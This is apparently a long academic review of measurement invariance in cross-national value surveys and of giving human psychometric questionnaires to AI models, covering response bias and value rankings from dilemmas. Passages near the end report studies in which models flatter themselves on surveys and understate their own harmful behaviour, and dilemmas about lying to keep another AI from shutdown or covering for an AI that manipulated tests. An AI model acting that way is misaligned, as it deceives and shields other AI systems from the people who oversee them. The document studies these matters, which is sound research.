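Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz (2008), in *Bringing Values Back In*, tested the 21-item PVQ on 39,596 people from 20 countries in the first round of the European Social Survey. When they analyzed each country separately, they could distinguish only five to eight of the ten values. For all countries together, they merged power with achievement, conformity with tradition, and universalism with benevolence, which left seven values. After they let four items also reflect a second value, the seven-value model passed the configural and metric invariance tests but clearly failed the scalar one.

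The longer PVQ-RR did no better at the scalar level. Schwartz and Cieciuch ran the three tests across their 49 cultural groups. They tested each broad group of values separately and made two adjustments to the self-enhancement model. The table gives the CFI at each level.

| Values | Configural | Metric | Scalar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven values, 21-item PVQ | .91 | .91 | .82 |
| Self-transcendence, PVQ-RR | .953 | .947 | .877 |
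| Openness to change, PVQ-RR | .941 | .930 | .823 |
| Conservation, PVQ-RR | .940 | .933 | .865 |
| Self-enhancement, PVQ-RR | .963 | .942 | .820 |

Making the loadings equal lowered the CFI only slightly, except for self-enhancement, where it fell by .021. Making the baselines equal lowered the CFI by between .068 and .122, far above the limit of .01. The problem with self-enhancement may reflect the societies as well as the questionnaire. The original model, without the two adjustments, fitted better in more developed countries (the correlation with the Human Development Index was .55). Schwartz and Cieciuch speculate that fine distinctions between kinds of self-interest matter less where people struggle to survive.

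Because the scalar test failed, Schwartz and Cieciuch advise against comparing average scores between groups, but they consider it legitimate to compare value hierarchies, the order of importance within each group. Comparing hierarchies is safe only when the gaps between values are large, because a higher baseline for the tradition items, for example, raises tradition's average and so can raise its place in a country's hierarchy. In the middle half of the 49 groups, centred averages ranged from +0.56 to +0.89 for caring and from −1.56 to −1.11 for dominance over people. Baseline errors of a few tenths couldn't reverse that order. But the medians for stimulation and concern for nature were −0.110 and −0.105, so which of the two comes first in a given country could easily depend on the translation.

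Comparisons between a few countries may still be possible. Davidov and colleagues compared Denmark with Spain after letting the baselines of five items differ. On the six-point scale, Spaniards scored 0.91 higher on security and 0.42 higher on power and achievement, while Danes scored 0.40 higher on hedonism. The other differences were 0.12 or less.

Some of those differences are more reliable than others. Both security items had equal baselines, but with only two items, a shift that affected both would have gone unnoticed. For conformity and tradition, only two of the four items had equal baselines, so the difference of 0.10 depends heavily on which two Davidov and colleagues kept. Even when countries' averages really differ, their people's scores overlap a lot. If scores in each country follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, a randomly chosen Spaniard would value security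 more than a randomly chosen Dane 74% of the time. For universalism and benevolence, where the difference was 0.12, the person from the country with the higher average would score higher 53% of the time.

Tests of approximate invariance give more encouraging results. In *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test*, Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues (2014) analysed answers to an earlier version of the revised PVQ from 3,011 people in eight countries. An exact test had supported comparing countries' averages for ten of the nineteen values, but not for the other nine, which included tradition, humility and both kinds of conformity. The approximate test supported the comparison for all nineteen, though stimulation, achievement and humility passed only after they raised the permitted variance from 0.01 to 0.02.

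That result is limited by its use of convenience samples, mostly from Europe. *Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy* also cites later simulations suggesting that groups may be ranked accurately only when the variance is at most 0.005 to 0.01. By that standard, a limit of 0.02 is too high.

### The index of emancipative values

The self-expression axis has a successor in Welzel's index of emancipative values, which covers twelve items in four parts:

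- autonomy, from the qualities people want children to learn
- equality between men and women
- choice, meaning acceptance of abortion, divorce and homosexuality
- voice, the priority people give to goals such as protecting freedom of speech

*The Index of Emancipative Values* (Sokolov, 2018) tested the index on World Values Survey data from ten culture zones, such as Latin America and the Islamic East. The index failed even the configural test. In the survey's sixth wave, every zone had at least one item with a loading below .30. Sokolov could estimate the model for five zones only after dropping the item on freedom of speech, and for three zones only after dropping the item on whether men should have priority when jobs are scarce. *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?* (Rudnev, 2016) recalls a similar failure with the older self-expression index, where the models never reached a solution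 because the countries differed too much.

Only the choice part had strong loadings in every zone, and it passed an approximate scalar test. At the country level, it passed in most waves, but some Muslim-majority countries stood out, including Algeria, Bangladesh, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia in the fourth wave. In most of these countries, acceptance of homosexuality was only weakly related to acceptance of abortion and divorce. Sokolov's explanation is that Islamic law treats homosexual acts as a crime but permits abortion and divorce under some conditions. If so, the weak relationship reflects a real feature of these societies rather than a fault in the questionnaire.

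Sokolov's comparison of simple averages for choice with averages from the approximate model indicates how much this distorts a ranking of countries. In three of four waves, the two sets of averages correlated at between .905 and .935. If the averages follow a bell curve, the two methods would put about 86 to 88% of country pairs in the same order. In the fourth wave the correlation was .817, which corresponds to about 80% under the same assumption. Most of the reversed pairs would be countries with similar scores.

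### Do the tests set the right standard?

Welzel has responded to such findings by rejecting the tests. They assume that the measure is reflective, meaning that a hidden value causes the answers, which should therefore correlate. In a formative measure, the answers together make up the value, much as a house, savings and other property make up a family's wealth. The parts need not correlate, because a family with a big house and no savings can be as rich as one with large savings and no house.

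In 2021, Welzel and colleagues argued that value measurement follows the formative logic, in which the parts of an index can substitute for each other. One society may be emancipative mainly because it treats women as equals, and another mainly because it accepts divorce and homosexuality, yet the same total can be correct for both. It would then be fair to compare P and Q, even though they reached the same position with different answers.

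Welzel also argues in *Measurement Equivalence?* that items have little room to correlate when a country's average is close to the end of a scale. Suppose half a country accepts divorce and 5% accept homosexuality, and everyone in the 5% also accepts divorce. The correlation between the two answers is only .23, the highest those percentages allow. In a country where half the people accept each, it could be 1. The tests would find different loadings in the two countries even if everyone understood the questions the same way.

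Welzel wants to judge a measure by how well it predicts other facts about countries. In *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence*, Welzel and Inglehart (2015) maintain that a construct can lack all coherence among individuals and still be strongly linked to other variables across countries. This is at least possible, since relations between countries needn't match those between people. In a reply that Rudnev (2016) posted under the title *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, Welzel complains that scholars who insist on internal coherence often reject a measure despite such links.

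Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, dispute each part of this. They find too little theory behind the claim that values are formative. They point out that factor models for ordered categories, which assume that people answer "yes" once they pass a threshold on a hidden scale, can deal with averages near the end of a scale. In the divorce example, such a model would recover the strong link behind the correlation of .23. They also object that links with other variables can't show that scores are comparable, because anyone who calculates those links across countries has already assumed it.

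*Against the Mainstream*, a reply to Meuleman and colleagues and other critics, argues that non-invariance is an artefact of groups having different averages on closed scales. *The Mismeasure of Culture* (2025) also argues that measurement invariance is rarely appropriate for comparative research in psychology.

Whether a measure is formative depends on its purpose, so neither side can be right about every questionnaire. *Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy* gives a good example of a formative measure, which covers mistaken beliefs about democracy, such as that military rule or theocracy can be an essential part of it. Someone can hold one of these beliefs without the other, and a count of them is still informative. *Advancing Comparative Research* sensibly recommends deciding on theoretical grounds whether a measure is reflective or formative before testing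 it. Schwartz's portraits are reflective by design, since all three tradition portraits are supposed to express the same motive. The formative argument therefore can't be used to defend comparisons of average PVQ scores.

The arithmetic argument is correct, but it doesn't explain all the failures. The whole emancipative index still failed when Sokolov tested it with a method for categorical answers. With Schwartz's questionnaires, the loadings were mostly similar enough, and the failures came from the baselines. Answers that pile up at the end of a scale can distort baselines, but so can translations and habits of answering, and Welzel's argument is no reason to ignore those.

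The critics have the better case on external links when both variables come from surveys. Suppose the true national averages of two attitudes are unrelated, but people in some countries tend to agree with everything. If this habit adds as much variance to each average as the real attitude does, the measured averages will correlate at .50. Sokolov's supplement includes a simulation of the same problem. A link with something recorded outside the survey, such as the fairness of elections, is better evidence, unless answering habits also vary with a country's wealth or schooling.

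Sokolov found that the emancipative index combines values that relate differently to political outcomes. Even a strong link between the index and democracy therefore does not show which of these values account for it. A country could score higher on values unrelated to democracy, and its higher total would then be misleading.

### Comparisons that hold up on either view

The safest comparisons are between people who answered the same questionnaire in the same country. The dispute does not undermine a finding that Spaniards who value security more also favour stricter policing. Young and old Spaniards, or speakers of Spanish and Catalan, may still read an item differently. It is also reasonable to compare the strength of such a relation between countries where the loadings are equal, as they roughly are for most of Schwartz's values. Researchers who prefer external links already rely on such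 relations.

Large differences between countries are also fairly secure if several methods agree on them. A country near the secular end of the map probably is more secular than one near the traditional end, because only a very large baseline error could reverse their order. The exact distance between them is much less certain. For countries close together on the map, even the order is doubtful. Defenders of the tests would want equal baselines before comparing them. Welzel would accept a strong correlation across a hundred countries as evidence, but that correlation can't show which of two particular countries is more secular.

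Following one country over time avoids some of these problems, because the translation can stay the same. But an item's meaning can change even if its wording doesn't, as happened with Inglehart's item on rising prices when inflation was high. Researchers should therefore test invariance between years as well as between countries.

Neither side's argument supports inferring an individual's values from a national average. If Marta, the nurse, moved from Denmark to Spain, she would still put benevolence first and power last, and her own answers would describe her values better than either country's average.

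## Giving human questionnaires to AI models

The PVQ consists only of text, so a researcher can give it to a language model as easily as to a nurse in Denmark or Spain. The model returns 57 numbers, and the usual scoring turns them into a profile. As in comparisons between countries, the profile can mislead if answers relate to values differently in the model than in the people psychologists wrote the questionnaire for.

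### From a prompt to a score

The wording of the prompt determines whom the questions are about. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models with three prompts. The neutral prompt only asked the model to complete a questionnaire and reply with a single number. Another asked it to answer as a typical human, and the last asked it to answer as itself, using functional analogues of human experiences. The prompts for the 40-item PVQ in *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) differ similarly. One asks about the model's "current internal state and preferences", while another asks which values are typical of its responses and behaviour. A model could reasonably deny having an internal state and still report that its responses favour caring for others.

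Researchers can give the model each questionnaire item in a fresh conversation or all the items in one. In a fresh conversation the model can't see its earlier answers, so it can't copy or try to match them. People remember their earlier answers, so a single conversation is closer to the human procedure. *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2025) compared both methods with the Llama models and found no significant differences.

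A model may reply with a bare number, a number with an explanation, or no number at all. Some researchers extract the number with a search program, and others restrict the model to valid options. Researchers can also ignore the reply and use the probability that the model gives to each number. These methods can give different results. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) used the written answers because earlier work had found them more reliable than the probabilities.

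Refusals can distort a profile if they are more common on some items than on others. In Plisiecki and colleagues' data, 7% of answers were missing under the neutral prompt, but only 3% when the models played a typical human. On one questionnaire about coping with stress, only two of the 50 models answered every item under the neutral prompt. A study that keeps only complete questionnaires may therefore select the models that most readily describe themselves in human terms. Stricter instructions reduce refusals, but they also make a model give a number even when the question may have no sensible answer for it.

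Models usually choose their words partly at random, so researchers often repeat the questions. Jung and colleagues ran each test five times, and *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) gave the 21-item PVQ 20 times to each model, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Averaging over repeats removes random variation but not a tendency that appears in every run.

Alpha and factor analysis depend on differences between respondents, but if a model fills in the PVQ 300 times, it is unclear whether the researcher has one respondent or 300. Jung and colleagues treat each model as an individual and report no alphas, since nobody knows what a proper sample of models would look like. Other researchers create a population by asking one model to play many people. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), 11 models playing such personas had average alphas between .79 and .86 on five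 personality traits, about as high as those of real people. But the personas differ because the researcher described them differently. The alphas show that the models play their parts consistently, but they are not evidence that the models themselves have these traits.

Confusing the two can also distort comparisons with people. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, collected 150,000 answers from each of 106 models and placed them in the same ten-value space as respondents to the World Values Survey. They conclude that models have values of their own, concentrated in a narrow region outside the range of human groups. For 11 of 21 representative models, the answers varied less than those of any national group. However, a model's spread comes from one system answering many times, so it would be fairer to compare it with the spread of one person's repeated answers than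 with differences among a country's many respondents.

### When models reproduce the human circle

The most favourable evidence comes from Rozen and colleagues, who gave the 57-item PVQ to six models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Each model answered it 300 times under each of five prompts. The researchers then mapped the correlations among the nineteen values and compared the maps with Schwartz and Cieciuch's map of people's answers. The table shows the range of distances from the human map across models and temperature settings (temperature controls how random the answers are). A distance of 0 is a perfect match.

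| Prompt | What it adds to the instructions | Distance from the human map |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Nothing | .42 to .92 |
| Names | A title and surname | .12 to .71 |
| Demographic | Age, gender, occupation and hobby | .15 to .75 |
| Persona | A short description written by the model | .22 to .58 |
| Value anchor | One value that the person holds | .10 to .23 |

With a value anchor, the model answers as someone who is, for example, "obeying all rules and laws". The average order of the values with this prompt also resembled the human order, with correlations from .75 to .85. Under the basic prompt, GPT-4 ranked obeying rules first (people rank it 16th) and caring 18th (people rank it first).

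Rozen and colleagues also found that anchors work because the models give the anchored value the highest score, its neighbours on the circle fairly high scores, and other values lower scores the farther they are from the anchor. Over 300 runs with different anchors, the correlations between values therefore trace the circle. The models have evidently learned which values go together in people, but much of this pattern is already in the wording of the portraits, as Pellert and colleagues found with embeddings. A model's ability to simulate 300 coherent people doesn't show what its own priorities are.

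The failure of the basic prompt is also less serious than it seems, because the human circle describes differences between people. If Marta filled in the PVQ 300 times in one week, her answers would barely vary, and we would have no reason to expect the small differences to form a circle. The models' inconsistent answers to portraits of the same value are more worrying, because Marta's ratings of two similar portraits should usually be close.

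### Separating trait from response bias

A model can also be consistent for a reason unrelated to the content of the items. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, tested this on 56 models in their default state, without personas. Ten were proprietary models from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and 46 were open models that anyone can download. All of them answered a 300-item questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), and their answers were compared with those of 20,993 people. The models also completed 24 scales and tasks about risk, such as choosing between lotteries, which 1,507 people had done in a laboratory.

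The personality questionnaire contains two kinds of item. Agreeing with a forward-keyed item, such as "I worry about things", indicates more of the trait, in this case neuroticism. Agreeing with a reverse-keyed item, such as "I keep my cool", indicates less. Meyer and colleagues assume that

answer = *m* + *k*(*θ* − *m*) + *b* + error

Here *m* is the midpoint of the scale, *θ* is the respondent's trait, and *k* is +1 for forward-keyed items and −1 for reverse-keyed ones. The response bias *b* is a tendency towards one end of the scale whatever the item is about. Over many items the errors cancel out, so the average answers to forward-keyed items (*F*) and reverse-keyed items (*R*) are

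*F* = *θ* + *b*

*R* = 2*m* − *θ* + *b*

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait:

trait = *m* + (*F* − *R*)/2

bias = (*F* + *R*)/2 − *m*

The midpoint of a scale from 1 to 5 is 3. Three hypothetical models have the same average score on forward-keyed items but different averages on reverse-keyed ones.

| Model | *F* | *R* | Trait | Bias |
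|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 3.5 | +0.5 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 3 | +1 |

All three would score 4 on a questionnaire with only forward-keyed items, but only A's answers are fully consistent with a high level of the trait. C agrees equally that it worries and that it keeps its cool, so its score is due entirely to bias. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) had already found that some models agreed both that they were introverted and that they were extraverted.

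The same logic applies to a group of respondents. If they differ mainly in the trait, the averages *F* and *R* correlate negatively across the group. If they differ mainly in bias, the correlation is positive. The correlations for the five traits ranged from −.69 to −.82 among people and from +.61 to +.81 among models. If trait and bias are independent, the share of the differences due to bias is (1 + correlation)/2, which gives 9 to 16% for people and 81 to 90% for models.

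Five of the models gave the same number to every item. Leaving them out lowers the models' correlations to between .55 and .74, which still puts the share due to bias at 78 to 87%.

These percentages apply to the differences between models' scores, not to how much of any one model's score is due to bias. If every model were equally and strongly agreeable, bias could explain all the differences between their scores even though their agreeableness was real. Meyer and colleagues found little sign of such shared traits, because the models' trait estimates clustered near the midpoint of the scale.

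More capable models are less biased, though the evidence for this is uneven. Among the open models, which had 1 to 70 billion parameters, larger ones were only slightly less biased, and the correlation between size and bias (−.14 to −.25) wasn't significant for any trait. Proprietary models had an average absolute bias of .23 across personality and risk instruments, compared with .48 for open models. The average human profile had a bias of .09, but averaging lowers this figure because individual biases cancel out. The proprietary models were about as biased as the typical person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, but about twice as biased on openness and extraversion. These comparisons are rough because they include only ten proprietary models.

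### Why biased scores look reliable

Response bias can produce a high alpha. When all the items on a scale are forward-keyed, models that tend to pick high numbers score higher on every item than models that tend to pick low ones. The items then correlate strongly across models even if none of the models has the trait.

Reverse-keyed items break this pattern. The researcher flips the answers to these items before scoring, so that a high number always means more of the trait. Suppose that five of ten items are reverse-keyed and the models differ only in bias. A model that favours high numbers scores high on five items and low on the other five. Of the 45 pairs of items, 20 correlate positively and 25 negatively, so the average correlation is slightly below zero.

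Meyer and colleagues found almost exactly this. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the average correlation between items was .61 and alphas ran from .85 to .96. On balanced instruments, the average correlation fell to about zero, and one task had an alpha of −.52. Across all 29 instruments, the proportion of reverse-keyed items correlated at −.95 with the average correlation between items, compared with −.41 among people. The result held under ten ways of prompting the models, with correlations between −.83 and −.95. Reversing the order of the answer options on every item didn't help, because a preference for one end still affects all items in the same way.

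Some models favoured the high end of the scale and others the low end, so the bias is not just a habit of agreeing. In the risk tasks, a model might keep choosing the option labelled B, whether B was the risky lottery or the safe one. Observing choices instead of asking for ratings therefore does not protect against this bias unless the researcher also varies which option gets which label.

Repeated trials can't detect the problem either, since each model's bias was fairly stable. *GYROval* (2026) lists the reliability evidence in earlier studies of models' values. One of these studies gave the 57-item Schwartz Value Survey to 30 models, and its evidence included repeated trials. A model that tends to choose high numbers would pass this check.

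### Does this carry over to values?

Meyer and colleagues tested personality and risk, and leave open whether the results extend to other domains. The PVQ looks vulnerable to response bias because it has no reverse-keyed items. Rating a portrait as "very much like me" always counts in favour of its value, so a high alpha from models could come from response bias alone.

But PVQ scores are centred, unlike those of most personality scales. If a model adds the same bias *b* to all 57 ratings, centring removes it, just as it removes a person's tendency to give high ratings. In this simple case, the order of the values and the gaps between them are correct even though every raw score is wrong. The bias remains in comparisons of uncentred scores.

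The safeguard weakens near the ends of the scale. If a model had Marta's priorities and a bias of +1, its benevolence rating of 5.5 and self-direction rating of 5.0 could both become 6, the top of the scale. Security, achievement and power would rise to 5, 4 and 2.5. After centring, benevolence and self-direction would tie at +1.3, although benevolence really came first. A model that answers 6 to everything would get a centred score of zero on all nineteen values, as if it had no priorities among them.

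The bias may also differ between items. Meyer and colleagues found it most stable within a single questionnaire, which gives some support to centring, but it was larger for risk (.51) than for personality (.30), so it can depend on content. If a model's bias towards high numbers is stronger on portraits about duty than on portraits about pleasure, centring leaves that difference in the profile, where it looks like a priority for duty over pleasure.

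Researchers could check this directly, though reverse-keyed portraits are hard to write. For example, someone who says they are unlike a person who finds wealth unimportant may love money or just care about it a little. Meyer and colleagues suggest an easier method, which they haven't tested. The researcher reverses the response scale on half the portraits, so that 6 means "not like me at all" instead of "very much like me". A model that answers 5 on the normal scale and 2 on the reversed one is responding to the portrait, while a model that answers 5 on both is responding to the number. Giving every portrait with both scales, in separate conversations, would yield an *F* and an *R* for each value without any new wording.

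### Tests of sexism, racism and morality

Jung and colleagues gave 17 models established questionnaires on sexism, racism and moral foundations. They checked reliability by making changes that shouldn't alter an answer. When they rephrased the items, most models were about as consistent as 150 human participants. Replacing the colon at the end of the prompt with a question mark left at least three quarters of the answers unchanged for most models.

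Reversing the order of the answer options reduced consistency much more. Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism questionnaire, which has six options, so random answers would match about 17% of the time. Jung and colleagues rate reliability as moderate overall, but for some models this result alone means the scores can't be interpreted.

Three correlations between tests went in the directions that human studies predict, but none was statistically significant. Models that scored higher on racism tended to score higher on sexism (.47). Those that valued authority more tended to score higher on benevolent sexism, the belief that women need men's protection (.43), and those that valued fairness more tended to score lower on hostile sexism (−.37). With 17 models, a correlation has to reach about .48 in either direction to be distinguishable from zero in a standard two-sided test.

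Jung and colleagues then had the models write reference letters, recommend neighbourhoods to people moving house, and give advice on moral dilemmas. The questionnaire scores had negative or weak positive correlations with the corresponding behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, scored low on sexism but filled women's reference letters with words about warmth and community, which can hurt applicants for senior jobs. The study used only one task per construct, and counting words is a crude measure of sexism, so the choice of tasks could partly explain the weak correlations. Still, an auditor who relied on the questionnaires would have missed the problem with the letters.

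One likely reason is that the items ask for opinions on sensitive subjects. Models are trained to reject statements such as "Women are too easily offended", but this training may have less effect when they are asked to write a reference letter.

### Answers that make a good impression

Reverse-keyed items can't expose socially desirable answering, which means choosing the answer that looks best instead of the most accurate one. A respondent who wants to look calm will deny worrying and claim to keep cool, just as a calm respondent would. Socially desirable answering counts as trait in Meyer and colleagues' equations.

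*Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) measured socially desirable responding by changing the instructions. Nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, each answered as 50 invented people with known personalities, once under instructions to be honest and once under instructions to make the best possible impression. The effect size was the average shift in score divided by the standard deviation of the shifts. With ordinary ratings, all nine models shifted significantly in the desirable direction on all five traits.

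The researchers then arranged the same 60 statements in 30 pairs. The statements in each pair concerned different traits but were almost equally desirable, differing by at most 0.18 points on a nine-point scale. The model had to say which one fitted better and by how much. Only four of the 45 shifts remained significant. Most scores from the pairs still correlated at .50 or more with the personalities the models were playing, though the ratings often matched those personalities more closely. The ratings had an advantage in this comparison because they produced 60 answers, while the pairs produced only 30.

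This shows that models can easily fake ratings when told to, but not how much they do so under a neutral prompt. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, come closer to ordinary use. Without telling models to make a good impression, they asked them, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer when a user objects. For harmful behaviours, the models put their own rates 15 percentage points lower than those of capable AI agents in general.

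Answering to look good would probably raise a model's benevolence score and lower its power score. People also usually rank benevolence above power, and developers train for roughly the same order, so a model with this profile may have the disposition or may just be giving the approved answers. Matched pairs of equally flattering portraits would help to compare tolerance with dependability, because both sound good. They are less useful for comparing caring with dominance over people, since few portraits of the two are equally flattering.

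### Items written for people

Apart from the problems with response formats, many items presuppose a human life. It is hard to say what "I like to go to parties" would mean if it were true of a language model. Content validity is how well a test's items fit the construct it is meant to measure. In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) assessed it for five Big Five questionnaires. The original human items didn't have sufficient content validity for models, but items adapted to models could.

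They gave the best of the five questionnaires to 244 models from 49 families. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores. Meyer and colleagues' 81 to 90% is a share of the differences between models, however small those are, so the two results don't conflict. The 3% could mean the models really are alike, in which case the scores might be accurate but of little use for choosing between them.

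The scores also failed to separate four of the five traits, which had correlations of at least .92. Training models to follow instructions appeared to shift their scores towards socially desirable traits. If models differ mainly in how much of this training they received, their scores on several desirable traits would rise together, which could explain the high correlations. Better items therefore did not settle what the scores measure.

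Plisiecki and colleagues found a similar merger across their 45 questionnaires, which covered personality, values and well-being. A single component accounted for 47.1% of the differences between models. Models at one end more readily endorsed statements about feelings and bodily sensations, while those at the other end favoured socially desirable statements. These two features and four others that human raters judged explained only 22.1% of the variation in how strongly items were related to the component.

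This could affect the PVQ's portraits of people who enjoy life's pleasures or seek excitement. A low hedonism score may show only that a developer trained the model not to claim pleasure. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 on the component and GPT-5.4-Pro scored −10.34, so even closely related models can differ greatly. Asking the model which option it would recommend to a user doesn't require it to claim experience, but it measures a different construct.

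Some researchers have instead written new questionnaires with items about what AI systems do. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes one whose items form reliable factors, but the models' answers still diverge from their behaviour.

### Newer models

Meyer and colleagues queried the proprietary models in April and May 2026, and the most recent ones included GPT-5.4. More capable models have appeared since. *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) tested 11 newer releases, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on a 68-item work survey. Each model answered as 100 real Lithuanian employees. In five of ten product lines, the newest release resembled the human data less than an earlier one did, and no line improved by more than chance could explain. The best model performed about as well as a simple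 statistical model fitted to other employees' answers.

Newer models are therefore not necessarily better at imitating human respondents. The survey doesn't show how these models answer for themselves, or whether their response bias has fallen further. Finding out takes little work, because a single model's answers to 300 short personality items, about half of them reverse-keyed, are enough to estimate both trait and bias.

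## Measuring an AI model's values from its choices and conversations

Researchers can also measure a model's values without asking it to describe itself. They can make the model choose between two actions, test which replies it favours when given a real message, or read its past conversations with users.

### Choosing between two actions

*DailyDilemmas* (Chiu, Jiang and Choi, 2024) gave six language models 1,360 everyday dilemmas, like whether to eat a dinner you dislike out of respect for the friend who worked hard to cook it, or to be honest and refuse it. GPT-4 wrote each dilemma from a short description of an everyday action, added a bad outcome for each choice, and then listed the people involved and the values at stake for them. These lists contained 301 different values.

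A value's score is the percentage of dilemmas involving that value in which the model picked the action that carries it, minus the percentage in which it picked the other action. If honesty appears in 100 dilemmas and the model picks the honest action in 55, the score is 55% minus 45%, or +10%. GPT-4-turbo scored +9.4% on truthfulness, while Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, scored −9.7%.

Most actions reflect several values. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) describes a dilemma from this set in which Emma must decide whether to disclose her health status. Disclosing it counts towards honesty, vulnerability, courage, empathy, compassion and love, so a model that chooses disclosure only for the sake of honesty is scored as favouring all six. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) avoids this by having the labelling model name one dominant value for each option, but this ignores the others.

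The dilemmas are also moderately realistic at best. Chiu, Jiang and Choi took 30 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and found the three closest dilemmas to each post. They judged only about half of these 90 dilemmas to be similar to the post they were matched with.

In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to situations a powerful AI system might face. They started from 1,040 simple questions, such as whether a model would lie to keep another AI from being shut off. Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned each question into ten detailed dilemmas, and the researchers drew 3,000 at random to form AIRiskDilemmas. In one, an AI system discovers that another AI has been manipulating its test results, but exposing it would halt trials that are helping terminally ill patients.

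Claude 3.5 Sonnet also named the values behind each action and sorted them into 16 classes. The researchers had derived these classes from Anthropic's and OpenAI's documents on how their models should behave. Two people rated the labels for 150 dilemmas on a scale from 1 (the value strongly opposes the action) to 5 (the value strongly supports it). The average rating was 4.25, and the raters agreed fairly well (weighted kappa = .61). The labels are therefore plausible, but this check doesn't test whether Claude overlooked a more important value.

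Researchers can also use theory to choose which values to set in conflict. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) uses twelve pairs from opposite sides of Schwartz's circle of values, such as power and universalism.

### From wins to a ranking

If a model exposes the cheating AI, truthfulness wins a match against protection. Chiu, Wang and colleagues turn the results of many such matches into ratings with the Elo system, which chess players use. For two values A and B with ratings *R*, the predicted chance that A wins is

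P(A wins) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If A leads by 100 points, the exponent is −0.25. Ten to that power is 0.56, and 1 ÷ 1.56 gives 64%.

| Lead in points | Predicted share of wins |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

In the standard procedure, all values start with the same rating. After each match, points move from the loser to the winner, and more points move if the win was unexpected. If at most 32 points can move per match, a value that leads by 100 gains 32 × (1 − .64), or about 12 points, for a win and loses about 20 for a defeat. Adding 500 points to every rating would not change the predictions, so Elo ratings, like centred scores, show only relative importance.

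Elo ratings change after every match, so they depend partly on the order of the matches, as *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) points out. The Bradley–Terry model avoids this by fitting all the matches at once. It can use the same curve and 400-point scale as Elo, and *The Token Games* (2026) uses it this way to rank models by their reasoning. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), which reuses AIRiskDilemmas, computes Elo ratings over repeated resamples of the matches. It also shuffles the order of the two actions, since a model may favour whichever comes first.

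All the leading models that Chiu, Wang and colleagues tested in 2025 put privacy first or second. Creativity, adaptability and learning came near the bottom.

### What the ranking leaves out

A rank doesn't show how far apart two values are. If privacy ranks first, its rating could be 5 points above the runner-up's, which predicts that the model will choose privacy over the runner-up 51% of the time, or 200 points above, which predicts 76%. The rating shows this gap, but not how firmly a model holds a value. A model that picks privacy with a probability of 64% in every dilemma gets the same rating as one that always picks it in 64% of the dilemmas and never in the rest. The second model has firm priorities that depend on the situation, and an auditor would want to know what they depend on.

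A model's value rankings depend partly on who is affected. Chiu, Wang and colleagues calculated separate ratings for values that concern humans and values that concern other AI systems. Averaged over ten models, justice ranked 6.9 places higher and privacy 5.9 places higher when they concerned humans. Truthfulness ranked 3.8 places higher when it concerned AI systems. A single ranking that covers both cases averages over these differences.

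The ratings also depend on what is at stake. If the dilemmas tend to set a serious breach of privacy against a small gain in creativity, the model will choose privacy whatever its general priorities are. Comparisons between models are more reliable because all of them face the same dilemmas. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 ranked care among their top three values, while GPT-4.1 ranked it tenth and Claude 3.7 Sonnet eleventh. In one dilemma, an AI writing teacher told to grade only technique finds a hidden cry for help in a student's essay. Of these four models, only Gemini and DeepSeek reported it.

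Forced choice also hides indifference. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) gave 24 models two extra options, "equal preference" and "depends". Some small Mistral models chose one of these in nearly every dilemma, and Gemma 3 4B answered "equal preference" about 70% of the time, while the Llama models mostly kept choosing an action. A forced ranking for those Mistral models is therefore based almost entirely on choices they would have declined to make if they could. It can still be useful, because an AI agent often has to do one thing or the other, but it shouldn't be read as a set of firm priorities.

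Finally, a ranking can't represent a cycle. Suppose a model answers as if it had three different orders, each a third of the time: privacy, care, truthfulness; care, truthfulness, privacy; and truthfulness, privacy, care. Privacy then beats care, care beats truthfulness, and truthfulness beats privacy, each in two thirds of their matches. Elo would give all three values about the same rating and predict a 50% win rate for every pair.

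Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found real cycles of this kind. They had seven open models compare 50 items in every possible pair, with four wordings and both orders. In dilemmas about a runaway car, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. Suppose one item usually beats a second, which usually beats a third. If a single ranking plus random noise explained the choices, the first item should beat the third at least as often as it beats the second, and at least as often as the second beats the third. The models broke this rule more than noise could explain, even when the wording and the order stayed the same.

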